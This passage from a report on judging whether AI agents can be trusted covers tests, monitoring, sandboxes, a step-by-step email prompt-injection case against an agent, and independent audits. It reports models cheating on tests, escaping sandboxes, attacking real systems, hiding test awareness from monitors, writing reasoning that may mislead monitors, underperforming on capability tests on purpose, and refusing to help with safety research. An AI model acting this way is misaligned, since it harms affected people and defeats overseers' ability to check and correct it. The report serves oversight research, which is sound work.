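Bad results are much more informative than clean ones, because a well-behaved agent has little reason to fake them. Suppose that a tester gives two agents the same 1,000 tasks, and that one cheats in 10 of them and the other in 500. A principal who needs honest work has good reason to avoid the second agent, whether or not that agent believed it was being tested. The first agent's result is harder to interpret, because a rate of 1 per cent could come from an agent that seldom cheats or from one that is better at noticing tests. The principal also should not use 0.99 as p in the formula unless the tasks are a fair sample of its own.

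Measured rates can also be too low because the monitor misses things. AISI treats its own counts of cheating in cybersecurity tests as lower bounds for that reason. Asking the models afterwards doesn't make up for what the monitor misses. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models called their own behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases and often described it as permitted.

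*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. AISI carried out the investigation after July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a cybersecurity test. The researchers replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in other companies' models.

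Tests can reveal dispositions nobody was looking for. In the April study, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research that they treated as objectionable. Souly and colleagues then ran into this themselves when Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format some text for the study because it concerned deception.

### Tests built from real use

If models recognise artificial tasks, testers can use genuine ones. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, an OpenAI paper, describes deployment simulation, which uses a representative sample of real conversations to simulate how a new model would handle them. According to the paper, this avoids most clues that the model is being tested and ensures that the tests resemble real use, so the remaining difficulties are simulating enough conversations and noticing the misbehaviour in them.

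Both difficulties increase the number of trials needed. If checks catch only half of all failures, the bound after n clean runs is 6/n instead of 3/n, so 300 runs support a failure rate of 2 per cent, not 1. The near-chance results on AISI's everyday tasks suggest that replaying past activity can work for ordinary jobs, but it helps less with new ones. An agent that has just received permission to spend money has no past purchases to replay, and a chance to steal a large sum may not occur once in a million old conversations.

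### Watching the agent at work

Monitoring in deployment observes the agent's real work, so there is no question of whether the trials resemble it. It can also detect ordinary mistakes and unauthorised actions as they happen. But a monitor that reports a problem after the shop has received the 980 euros only improves the estimate for the next purchase. To prevent the loss, it must be able to stop the payment, which makes it a limit on the agent as well as a source of evidence.

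Rare failures are hard to find in a large volume of records, even for the company that made the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests that had mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents. That search missed some records of tests with internet access, and staff found a fourth incident only while collecting material for an outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, using a first pass to select 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring about the records searched, to the extent that Claude can be relied on to notice serious incidents.

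AISI cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers do not yet understand well how effective many monitoring techniques are. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor that reads it could distinguish between agents that behave identically. For example, two agents might both decline to pay a fake shop, one because it noticed a false address and the other because it noticed it was being tested. If the second agent writes that down, the monitor can use Bayes' rule to update on evidence that the behaviour alone did not provide.

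The method depends on the agent continuing to write such things down, and training can stop it from doing so. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an online essay, reports that Anthropic accidentally let the written reasoning of two of its models affect how training changed them. The essay warns that this may have taught the models to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor but doesn't reflect how they decide. For example, a model might take shortcuts in 40 of 100 tasks and admit to 30 of them in its reasoning. If such training cuts the admissions to 10 while the model still takes 40 shortcuts, someone who reads only the reasoning will think the problem has shrunk by two-thirds.

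Even without such an accident, models often don't disclose that they recognise a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72 per cent of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11 per cent of interactions. Anyone who relied on disclosure would have thought that awareness was falling when it was rising.

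Models can also do more reasoning without writing it down. According to 凤凰网's account of the December findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A confession in the written reasoning is still strong evidence, just as cheating in a test is. The absence of a confession is weak evidence, and it is weaker for a model that can reason further without writing.

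### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to bypass what the model writes by examining its internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of test awareness in six openly available models. They built a *probe*, a simple formula that reads a model's internal activity and scores how much it treats a prompt as a test. Given one real prompt and one test prompt, the best probe for each model ranked them correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Yet when the models answered test questions, at least 93.9 per cent of the answers contained no sign of awareness. The probe's score for a prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention a test. (Heidari and colleagues also note that an outside evaluator once declined to assess a model because it mentioned being tested so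 often.)

The researchers then artificially strengthened the internal signal in four of the models, which clearly made some of them mention being tested more often. The signal can therefore influence what a model writes. It would be more useful to the principal to weaken the signal and see whether the model then steals, since this would measure invariance instead of awareness. That experiment would still depend on the probe having found the right signal, and a probe that is right 70 per cent of the time has not found all of it.

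Internal evidence can still correct a flattering interpretation of behaviour. Anthropic's own analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity indicates that the model was aware of crossing a line when it took reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal. From the behaviour alone, one might have concluded that it didn't understand what it was doing. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the internal evidence points to a failure of integrity rather than ability.

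Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, point out that most methods search a model for concepts people already have, such as deception. These methods would miss any distinctions the model uses for which people have no concept. Whether real models use such distinctions to any important extent is an open question. The second backdoor theorem gives a stronger reason for caution, because it describes an inspector who knows exactly what to look for and can examine the whole model, but still cannot find the backdoor.

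Developers therefore combine these kinds of evidence. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely. It cites experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. It acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Separately, it argues that its safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if it had misjudged the models, which is a claim about the models' capabilities rather than their dispositions.

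## How far can limits on an AI system replace confidence in it?

Anthropic argues that its safeguards would prevent much of the harm even if it had misjudged its models. This reflects an old idea in computer security, that someone who can't tell whether a program is well behaved can still control what it can do. Such limits mostly reduce L, the loss if the agent fails. A principal who uses them needs less confidence in the agent but more in the limits.

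### The common limits

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the permissions that its task requires. A shopping agent has to read shop pages and make one payment. It doesn't need access to the principal's mailbox, and without that access it can't leak emails even if a fake shop manipulates it. But nobody knows exactly what a task requires until it is done. If the shop emails a confirmation code, the agent can't finish the purchase without mailbox access. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) point out in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that each permission makes an agent more useful but also makes its mistakes more harmful.

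An agent that writes and runs code often works in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks the agent can reach. If the sandbox contains only a copy of a company's database, an agent that wipes the copy leaves the original intact.

Spending caps need rate limits. An agent that may pay 80 euros at a time, with no limit on frequency, could spend 4,000 euros in 50 purchases overnight. If it can pay only twice a day and the principal checks the account every evening, it can lose at most 160 euros before anyone notices.

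The loss shrinks further if the principal can undo what the agent did. In *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise research on language-model security for often overlooking how hard financial transactions are to reverse. They describe a protocol that holds the buyer's money in escrow until another agent, the evaluator, has judged whether the delivery meets the agreed terms. The buyer can get the money back if nothing arrives, but an attacker who gains control of the evaluator can release it to a thief.

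### A malicious email, step by step

These limits help less when an agent needs broad permissions and also reads text written by strangers. A language model can mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction from its principal, and an attack that exploits this is called a *prompt injection*. Training and filters stop some of these attacks but don't guarantee protection. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design meant to keep an agent secure even when a model is fooled. It separates the model that reads untrusted text from the component that acts.

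Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the top email in the mailbox to the attacker's address.

1. The user's request carries the label *trusted*. The planner, a language model that chooses which tools to use, reads the request and asks for the emails.
2. The mail tool returns the emails with the label *untrusted*, because strangers can write to the mailbox.
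3. FIDES stores the emails in memory and shows the planner only a name that stands for them. The planner has therefore still read nothing but trusted text.
4. The planner passes this name to a second language model and asks for a summary. The second model reads the attacker's order and may even try to obey it, but it has no tools and can only write text. FIDES stores the summary out of the planner's sight and labels it untrusted.
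5. The planner asks to send the stored summary to the manager. Ordinary software checks this request against a fixed rule. The planner chose the action and the recipient on the basis of trusted text alone, so the software sends the message.

A simpler agent, whose planner reads the emails itself, could also use labels and checks. Once the planner had read the attacker's email, the software would treat all the planner's later choices as untrusted and block any message to the attacker, but it would also block the summary meant for the manager. FIDES hides the emails from the planner so that the agent can still do such tasks.

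A separate rule protects secrets. Each piece of data carries a list of the people allowed to read it, and anything derived from several pieces may go only to people on all of their lists. If Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one email and Ben, Cleo and Dan may read another, a summary of both can go only to Ben and Cleo. This rule would keep the mailbox's contents from the attacker even if the planner had been fooled. It would also keep the summary from the manager if the manager weren't on every list.

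Sometimes the planner has to know what a text contains before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then force the second model to answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, and the principal can decide to let the planner act on that answer. A yes-or-no answer limits the attacker's influence to one bit, but that may be enough. For example, if a shopping planner asks whether a shop looks genuine, a fake shop only needs the second model to answer yes.

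### What FIDES achieves and what it costs

FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a public benchmark of agent tasks and attacks, when it had suitable rules. Without them, practical attacks succeeded against every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES. The protection FIDES showed with the rules is stronger evidence than a clean test record, because the planner never reads the email and the check doesn't depend on how persuasive it is.

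Costa and colleagues compared how many tasks FIDES and a basic planner completed. With the rules switched off, FIDES completed 6.3 per cent fewer, because hiding and revealing text took extra steps. With the rules enforced, it completed 8 per cent more when both used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 16 per cent more when both used the company's o1 reasoning model. So a principal who has to enforce such rules gets more work done with FIDES, while one who faces no attackers gets slightly less done.

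The guarantee is also limited. The attacker can still corrupt the summary, so the manager may read that the project is on schedule when it isn't. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses may also be able to infer part of what the hidden emails contained. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would essentially mean forbidding the agent from taking outwardly visible actions after it had read anything secret.

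More importantly, FIDES protects the principal from strangers who write to the agent, but it assumes that the language models themselves are trustworthy. If an agent's maker had trained it to serve someone else's interests, it could act against the principal without receiving a malicious email, because the software would treat the agent's own choices as trusted. Only the rule about secrets would restrict it, and that rule doesn't stop it from paying the wrong shop.

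### The argument from inability

Developers sometimes argue that a system could not cause a particular harm even if it tried. The argument works because the chance of harm on any one task is a product:

P(harm) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

If the chance that a harmful attempt succeeds is small enough, the principal can assume the worst about the agent's disposition and still use it. For the agent that could wipe a database, the principal can accept a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000. If only one attempt in 200,000 would succeed, the principal doesn't need to know how often the agent tries. If one attempt in 100 would succeed, the agent must try in no more than 1 task in 1,000, and by the 3/n rule, establishing that takes about 3,000 clean trials. If half of all attempts would succeed, it takes about 150,000 trials. As the agent becomes more capable and its attempts more likely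 to succeed, the principal has to rely on evidence about behaviour again, with all its problems.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model can't do something. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not use these tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. Drawing also on past trends and information from Anthropic, METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR (2026) was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

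Developers rely on such judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rates the risk from automated AI research as low, partly because the model remains well below the level of the company's human researchers. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) worries about similar arguments in Anthropic's tests for biological risks. He agrees that Mythos 5.2 has probably not crossed the company's next threshold, but observes that each model scores a little higher than the last, and he doubts that the tests will give advance warning of the model that substantially increases the risk. A model can also fail a capability test on purpose, which would make it look less dangerous than it is.

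The argument that an agent cannot cause harm because a barrier stops it weakens in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. The day before the models got out, the people running that environment could have truthfully said that they knew of no such flaw. Models are also getting better at finding flaws. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in a test, compared with 81.3 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5.

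### Do models stay in a weak sandbox?

If a model can leave its sandbox, the principal needs to know whether it will. Anthropic put its models in deliberately weakened sandboxes and published the results in November 2026. According to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the more than 1,800 scenarios in one test. The figure was 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

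A related test, Siren, distinguishes looking outside a boundary from misusing what is there. It gives a model a routine software task and places something useful just beyond the boundary. Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. They used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Which figure matters depends on what lies outside. A principal may not mind an agent that looks at a spare software tool and leaves it alone, but looking at patients' medical records is already harmful.

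Anthropic gave every model the same weak sandboxes, so the drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent reflects a change in the models. The figures are therefore behavioural evidence. They don't show how often a well-built sandbox fails or, as 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, how often agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary use. Real tasks seldom combine a gap in the boundary with something tempting behind it, and Siren's models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products.

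Other considerations make the low figures less reassuring. cheema notes that, by Anthropic's account, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 are the most situationally aware of its recent models, so some of the improvement may come from recognising that the temptations are planted. 杨 adds that Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better in Siren, which makes it hard to predict whether the next one will. Also, an agent that gives in to 3.1 per cent of temptations, independently each time, has a 96 per cent chance of giving in at least once in 100 temptations.

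Faisal reports that describing the sandbox to the models and giving them six rules, including one to stop and report when they lacked something they needed, made them 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside it. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Faisal concludes that clear rules do more than any barrier. That may be true of an agent that oversteps because it misunderstands its task, but one that is dishonest or under an attacker's control can ignore the rules. According to 杨, Anthropic warns that such measures don't replace configuring the sandbox correctly and fixing its flaws.

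### Harm that the limits allow

An agent can do harm while staying within its limits. In the cybersecurity test that led Mythos 5 to attack outsiders, AISI had deliberately left internet access on, a standard practice that it has since changed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), 9 of the 43 runs affected real people and organisations. Any permission carries the same problem on a small scale. A shopping agent with an 80-euro cap can still lose 80 euros, and an agent that may answer customers' emails can promise refunds the company never meant to give.

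People also make mistakes when they set up limits. Anthropic reports that all four break-ins by Claude models that had been connected to the internet by mistake happened in tests built by the same outside partner. One of them, in January 2026, went unnoticed until August. When many tests share a set-up, one error can weaken them all, so 100 such sandboxes may offer little more assurance than one.

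Barriers are easier to test than agents, which may behave better when they are being tested, because a network block works the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Before the agent starts work, the principal can try to reach a forbidden address from inside the sandbox. This would reveal a connection left open by mistake, but not a flaw that nobody had thought to look for.

### Why limits loosen

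Limits also get in the way of legitimate work, which gives people a reason to relax them. In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in its system card that the filters on Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless requests. Pogorelec reports that in early tests of Fable 5.2 two months later, the filters blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. That is possible if the company removed mostly false alarms, but it is impossible to tell from the number of blocked requests alone.

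Mao and colleagues distinguish levels of autonomy that an agent could move through as its limits loosen. A supervised agent makes only pre-approved kinds of payment, and people decide the exceptions. A delegated agent makes many kinds of payment within set policies, and people review them periodically. A fully autonomous agent receives only general goals and constraints. An agent's record under tight limits is weak evidence of how it would behave under looser ones, but a principal may still be tempted to move it up a level after a year without trouble.

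Limits can also weaken in practice even when the settings don't change. Costa and colleagues warn that people grow tired of repeatedly confirming an agent's actions. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and 199 requests are harmless, its principal will probably soon approve them all without reading them.

### Limits set by the receiving party

The shop, bank or public office that receives an agent's request can also set its own limits. In the briefing *Know Your Agent*, Loosemore (2026) advises senior managers not to count on recognising agents. An agent that works through a customer's own browser or phone may look exactly like the customer. A valid login shows that someone controls the account, but doesn't prove that a person made the request.

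Loosemore recommends checking an agent's identity and signed permission when it presents them, and limiting consequential actions whether or not it does. The receiving party can cap the amount, ask the customer for fresh confirmation before anything unusual or irreversible, issue a receipt and provide a way to undo the action. These limits work even if the agent shows no credentials or an attacker has taken it over. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show promise, but doesn't know whether the approach will work for benefits, health care or housing.

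A limit set by the receiving party protects the principal only if that party is honest. A fake shop won't cap what it takes, so in the laptop example the useful limit is the bank's. Separate caps also add up, so an agent that may spend 80 euros at each of 20 shops can spend 1,600 euros in total. Requests for confirmation have to reach the customer by a route the agent doesn't control, because the agent can answer any question that appears in the browser it is operating.

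## What does an independent audit or certificate add?

An auditor can test an agent and inspect its maker's training records on behalf of many principals. Few shoppers will make 150 test purchases before they rely on an agent, and none can inspect those records. Hardly any principal would pay 300,000 euros alone for the test runs needed to rule out a rare disaster such as a wiped database, but a thousand could share the cost for 300 euros each. An auditor can also examine what a developer has good reason to keep secret, such as its security arrangements. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) rests much of its case for auditing AI developers on outsiders' need for an expert's judgement of information that the company can't publish.

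### Trusting the auditor instead of the agent

An audit report is testimony. The principal no longer has to judge the agent, but has to judge whether the auditor knew how to test it, saw enough of it and was free to report the results. Take the marketplace in which nine in ten agents are good, and assume that good agents always pass the audit. Write d for the chance that an honest auditor catches a bad agent, and h for the chance that the auditor is honest. If a dishonest auditor passes everyone, a bad agent gets a certificate with probability 1 − hd, so

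P(good | certificate) = 0.9 / [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − hd)]

The auditor's competence and access determine d, the chance that an honest auditor catches a bad agent. The auditor's independence determines h, the chance that the auditor is honest. The uncapped laptop purchase requires a probability of 0.98, which the certificate provides only if hd is at least about 0.82. If d is 0.9, h must be at least 0.91. If h is only 0.8, better tests can't make the certificate sufficient, because hd would be only 0.8 even if an honest auditor caught every bad agent.

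A second audit helps if it can fail independently of the first. When hd is 0.7 for each of two auditors, one certificate raises the probability to 0.968 and two independent ones raise it to 0.99. But if both auditors rely on the same misleading company documents, the second certificate may add nothing.

The principal also has to check what the auditor tested. An audit that finds a model unlikely to help anyone build a weapon does not give reason to expect a shopping agent built on it to recognise fake shops. Brundage and colleagues want audits to start with the companies that develop the models, because every product built on a model inherits its faults. They accept that somebody must still assess each product where it is used.

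### An assessment from start to finish

The developer usually starts the audit. Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 companies chose whether to take part, and confidential contracts gave them much influence over the timing and scope of the audit and the publication of its results. Most evaluators had only the same access as an ordinary user.

METR's work with Anthropic is better documented than most. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the work people gave it. Anthropic supplied the full report, including five passages removed from the public version, and a draft of its own internal critique. It also answered more than two dozen questions. METR added its own measurements of how well the model performs long software tasks.

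The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls an assessment *confirmatory* if the assessor examines how the developer ran its tests and whether the results support its conclusions. An assessor who uses independent methods instead may find something the developer never looked for, but needs more time and access.

An investigation after an accident can have narrower terms. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment. They had agreed in advance to answer seven questions, and OpenAI could redact their account, which ran to more than 90 pages. They reported that OpenAI had cut nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the seven questions, but the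 agreed terms did not cover others.

Redaction mattered much more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and did so. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. The lack of a veto protects those conclusions, but readers still can't follow the reasoning behind them. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers are relying on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

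Finally, audit results go out of date. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during a single month. If a developer updates its system every two weeks and an audit takes six weeks, the report will describe a system three updates old. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes, as could happen if the developer adds a tool or loosens a filter.

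Sometimes the evaluator cannot properly test the final version of a system. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was effective, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own claims.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell a brief review from a deep investigation. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

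| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | several versions of the model, its written reasoning, a few internal documents | gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | months; $1 million or more | some of the model's internals, logs, decision records, staff in several teams | undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
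| AAL-3, high | years; several million dollars a year | all models and training data, and any process or decision | collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous; several million dollars a year | everything, with tamper-evident logs and surprise inspections | entirely new ways of evading checks |

At AAL-1, the auditor takes the company's statements largely at face value. The principal who relies on such an audit is still trusting the developer not to lie, which an audit is often supposed to make unnecessary. Only the two highest levels aim to rule out deliberate deception, and in January 2026 neither was feasible. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if large investments began soon. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest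 in seeing the field grow.)

They also warn auditors against drawing conclusions about a company from its best-known product. A developer may have an exemplary public chatbot and a much less restricted version for its own staff. An auditor who examines only the chatbot can write an accurate report that still misleads readers about the company.

### Auditors depend on their tests

Even an honest and competent auditor adds little if the available tests reveal little. In February 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that Apollo Research had examined an early version of the model and declined to give a formal assessment of its alignment. Preliminary tests had found nothing egregious. But because the model so often remarked that it might be in a test, Apollo expected to learn little without substantial further experiments, which would have taken too long.

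That refusal was more useful than a certificate would have been, because a clean report based on those tests would have looked like evidence even though d was close to zero. An auditor who is paid only for a finished report has a reason to issue one anyway.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes the kind of access that would have helped. *Black-box* access lets an evaluator see only what goes into a model and what comes out, while *white-box* access extends to its internal workings. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the model's thoughts about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. The experiment shows directly that the model's belief that it was being tested affected its behaviour,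 but an evaluator can't run such an experiment without permission to edit the reasoning.

Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because models often recognise a test without writing that down. Apollo therefore asks developers to give outside evaluators the same tools as their own testers, including those that suppress a model's awareness of being tested. Apollo would benefit commercially from this, but its experiment with o3 supports the request well. Even with access to the whole model, however, evaluators cannot detect some backdoors.

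### Who pays?

The best evidence on how payment affects auditing comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions, and each factory chose and paid its own. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to test a different system in about half of 473 factories, picked at random. For two years, they randomly assigned auditors to these factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

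Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59 per cent actually did. The auditors had therefore caught at most about 12 per cent of offenders, so hd was at most 0.12. In the marketplace for agents, such an audit would raise the chance of picking a good agent from 0.9 to about 0.91. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that was really over the limit. The factories also cut their pollution, which suggests that they had counted on lenient reports.

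The lesson about incentives probably carries over to AI, because the auditors in Gujarat knew how to measure smoke and still reported false readings when their customers preferred them. The remedy is harder to copy, because an inspector can remeasure a chimney's smoke, but nobody has a correct reading of a model's alignment to compare with the auditor's. Random assignment also requires many auditors who can do the same job, and few organisations can assess a leading model. The experiment also changed several things at once, so a central fund without the repeat measurements might achieve much less.

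A second team can repeat parts of an AI audit, for example by rerunning a sample of the capability tests and comparing the scores. Brundage and colleagues want an official body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States.

Current practice is far from the Gujarat design. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic itself chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which lets the evaluators watch models in training and speak directly to staff. Each company expects to invest at least a billion dollars in such work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

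Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, even though Anthropic says pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's defence is that neither exists yet. Stanciuc also notes that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't clearly meet that standard. A firm of its size might easily give up the evaluation fee, but would find it harder to give up a tool that its staff use every day.

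### Ties other than money

METR avoids the problem of fees because it is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. In October 2026, six of its staff began working inside Anthropic's offices. A week later, Aswad (2026) wrote *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* for the law and policy site Just Security, posing what she called "inconvenient questions" about whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

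Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR whenever it chooses. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside.

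Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that includes METR. He objects that many of them have the same charitable funders and share staff with each other and with the industry. The forum has a written standard for independence, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its employment check misses recent jobs and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening one report in the hope of being invited to write the next. That problem would remain even if a government paid for every evaluation, as long as the company decided which evaluators got access.

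METR's record is the best answer to these critics. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review which found that Anthropic's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR released the original review alongside a version updated for the changes Anthropic planned to make. It also disclosed the heavy redactions in November. An evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would have been unlikely to do either. Still, published criticism can't show how much an evaluator held back, and Gyges is right that Anthropic could end the arrangement. Doing so would hurt Anthropic only if its customers or regulators noticed and cared.

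Strict rules about past employment would also exclude many of the people who understand these systems best, because most of the expertise is inside the companies. Brundage and colleagues prefer waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports that the company accused them of violating clear policies on sensitive information. Korbak said that OpenAI had instead privately cited the way he communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He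 said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. According to their joint letter, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI denies that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out, but it hasn't explained publicly what the researchers did, so outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may be justified in dismissing someone who gives an evaluator more than the contract allows. But the three researchers fear that the episode has discouraged open disagreement. If they are right, evaluators at OpenAI will learn less from interviews even though their formal access is unchanged. Contracts could reduce this risk by stating in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and by protecting staff who keep to those terms.

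### Who applies for a certificate?

A voluntary certificate can mislead even when the certifier is honest, because the applicants aren't a random sample. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse selection in online "trust" certifications and search results*, studied the seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. He checked sites certified by TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier, against ratings from a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. About 5.4 per cent of the certified sites were untrustworthy, more than twice the rate of 2.5 per cent among the other sites.

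Almost any site could meet TRUSTe's requirements, and sites with something to hide had the most to gain from certification. The same could happen with agents. If 10 of every 100 agents are bad and all 10 buy a badge, but only 45 of the 90 good agents do, then an agent with a badge has a 45/55, or about 82%, chance of being good. The chance is 90% for an agent chosen at random and 100% for one without a badge.

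In TRUSTe's defence, it certified privacy practices and Edelman measured something else, but few visitors would have read the seal so narrowly. Edelman also found that sites with the Better Business Bureau's stricter seal were slightly more trustworthy than average, so adverse selection isn't inevitable. Certificates can also go out of date if sites aren't rechecked. In 2014, TRUSTe settled US Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised.

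The TRUSTe result may not apply to METR's assessments, because a frontier audit is much harder to pass than TRUSTe's early reviews were. It is more relevant to the cheap badges that makers of ordinary shopping agents might buy. Brundage and colleagues fear a related problem in markets without audits, where careless developers can make the same claims as careful ones while spending less.

### Law and policy in late 2026

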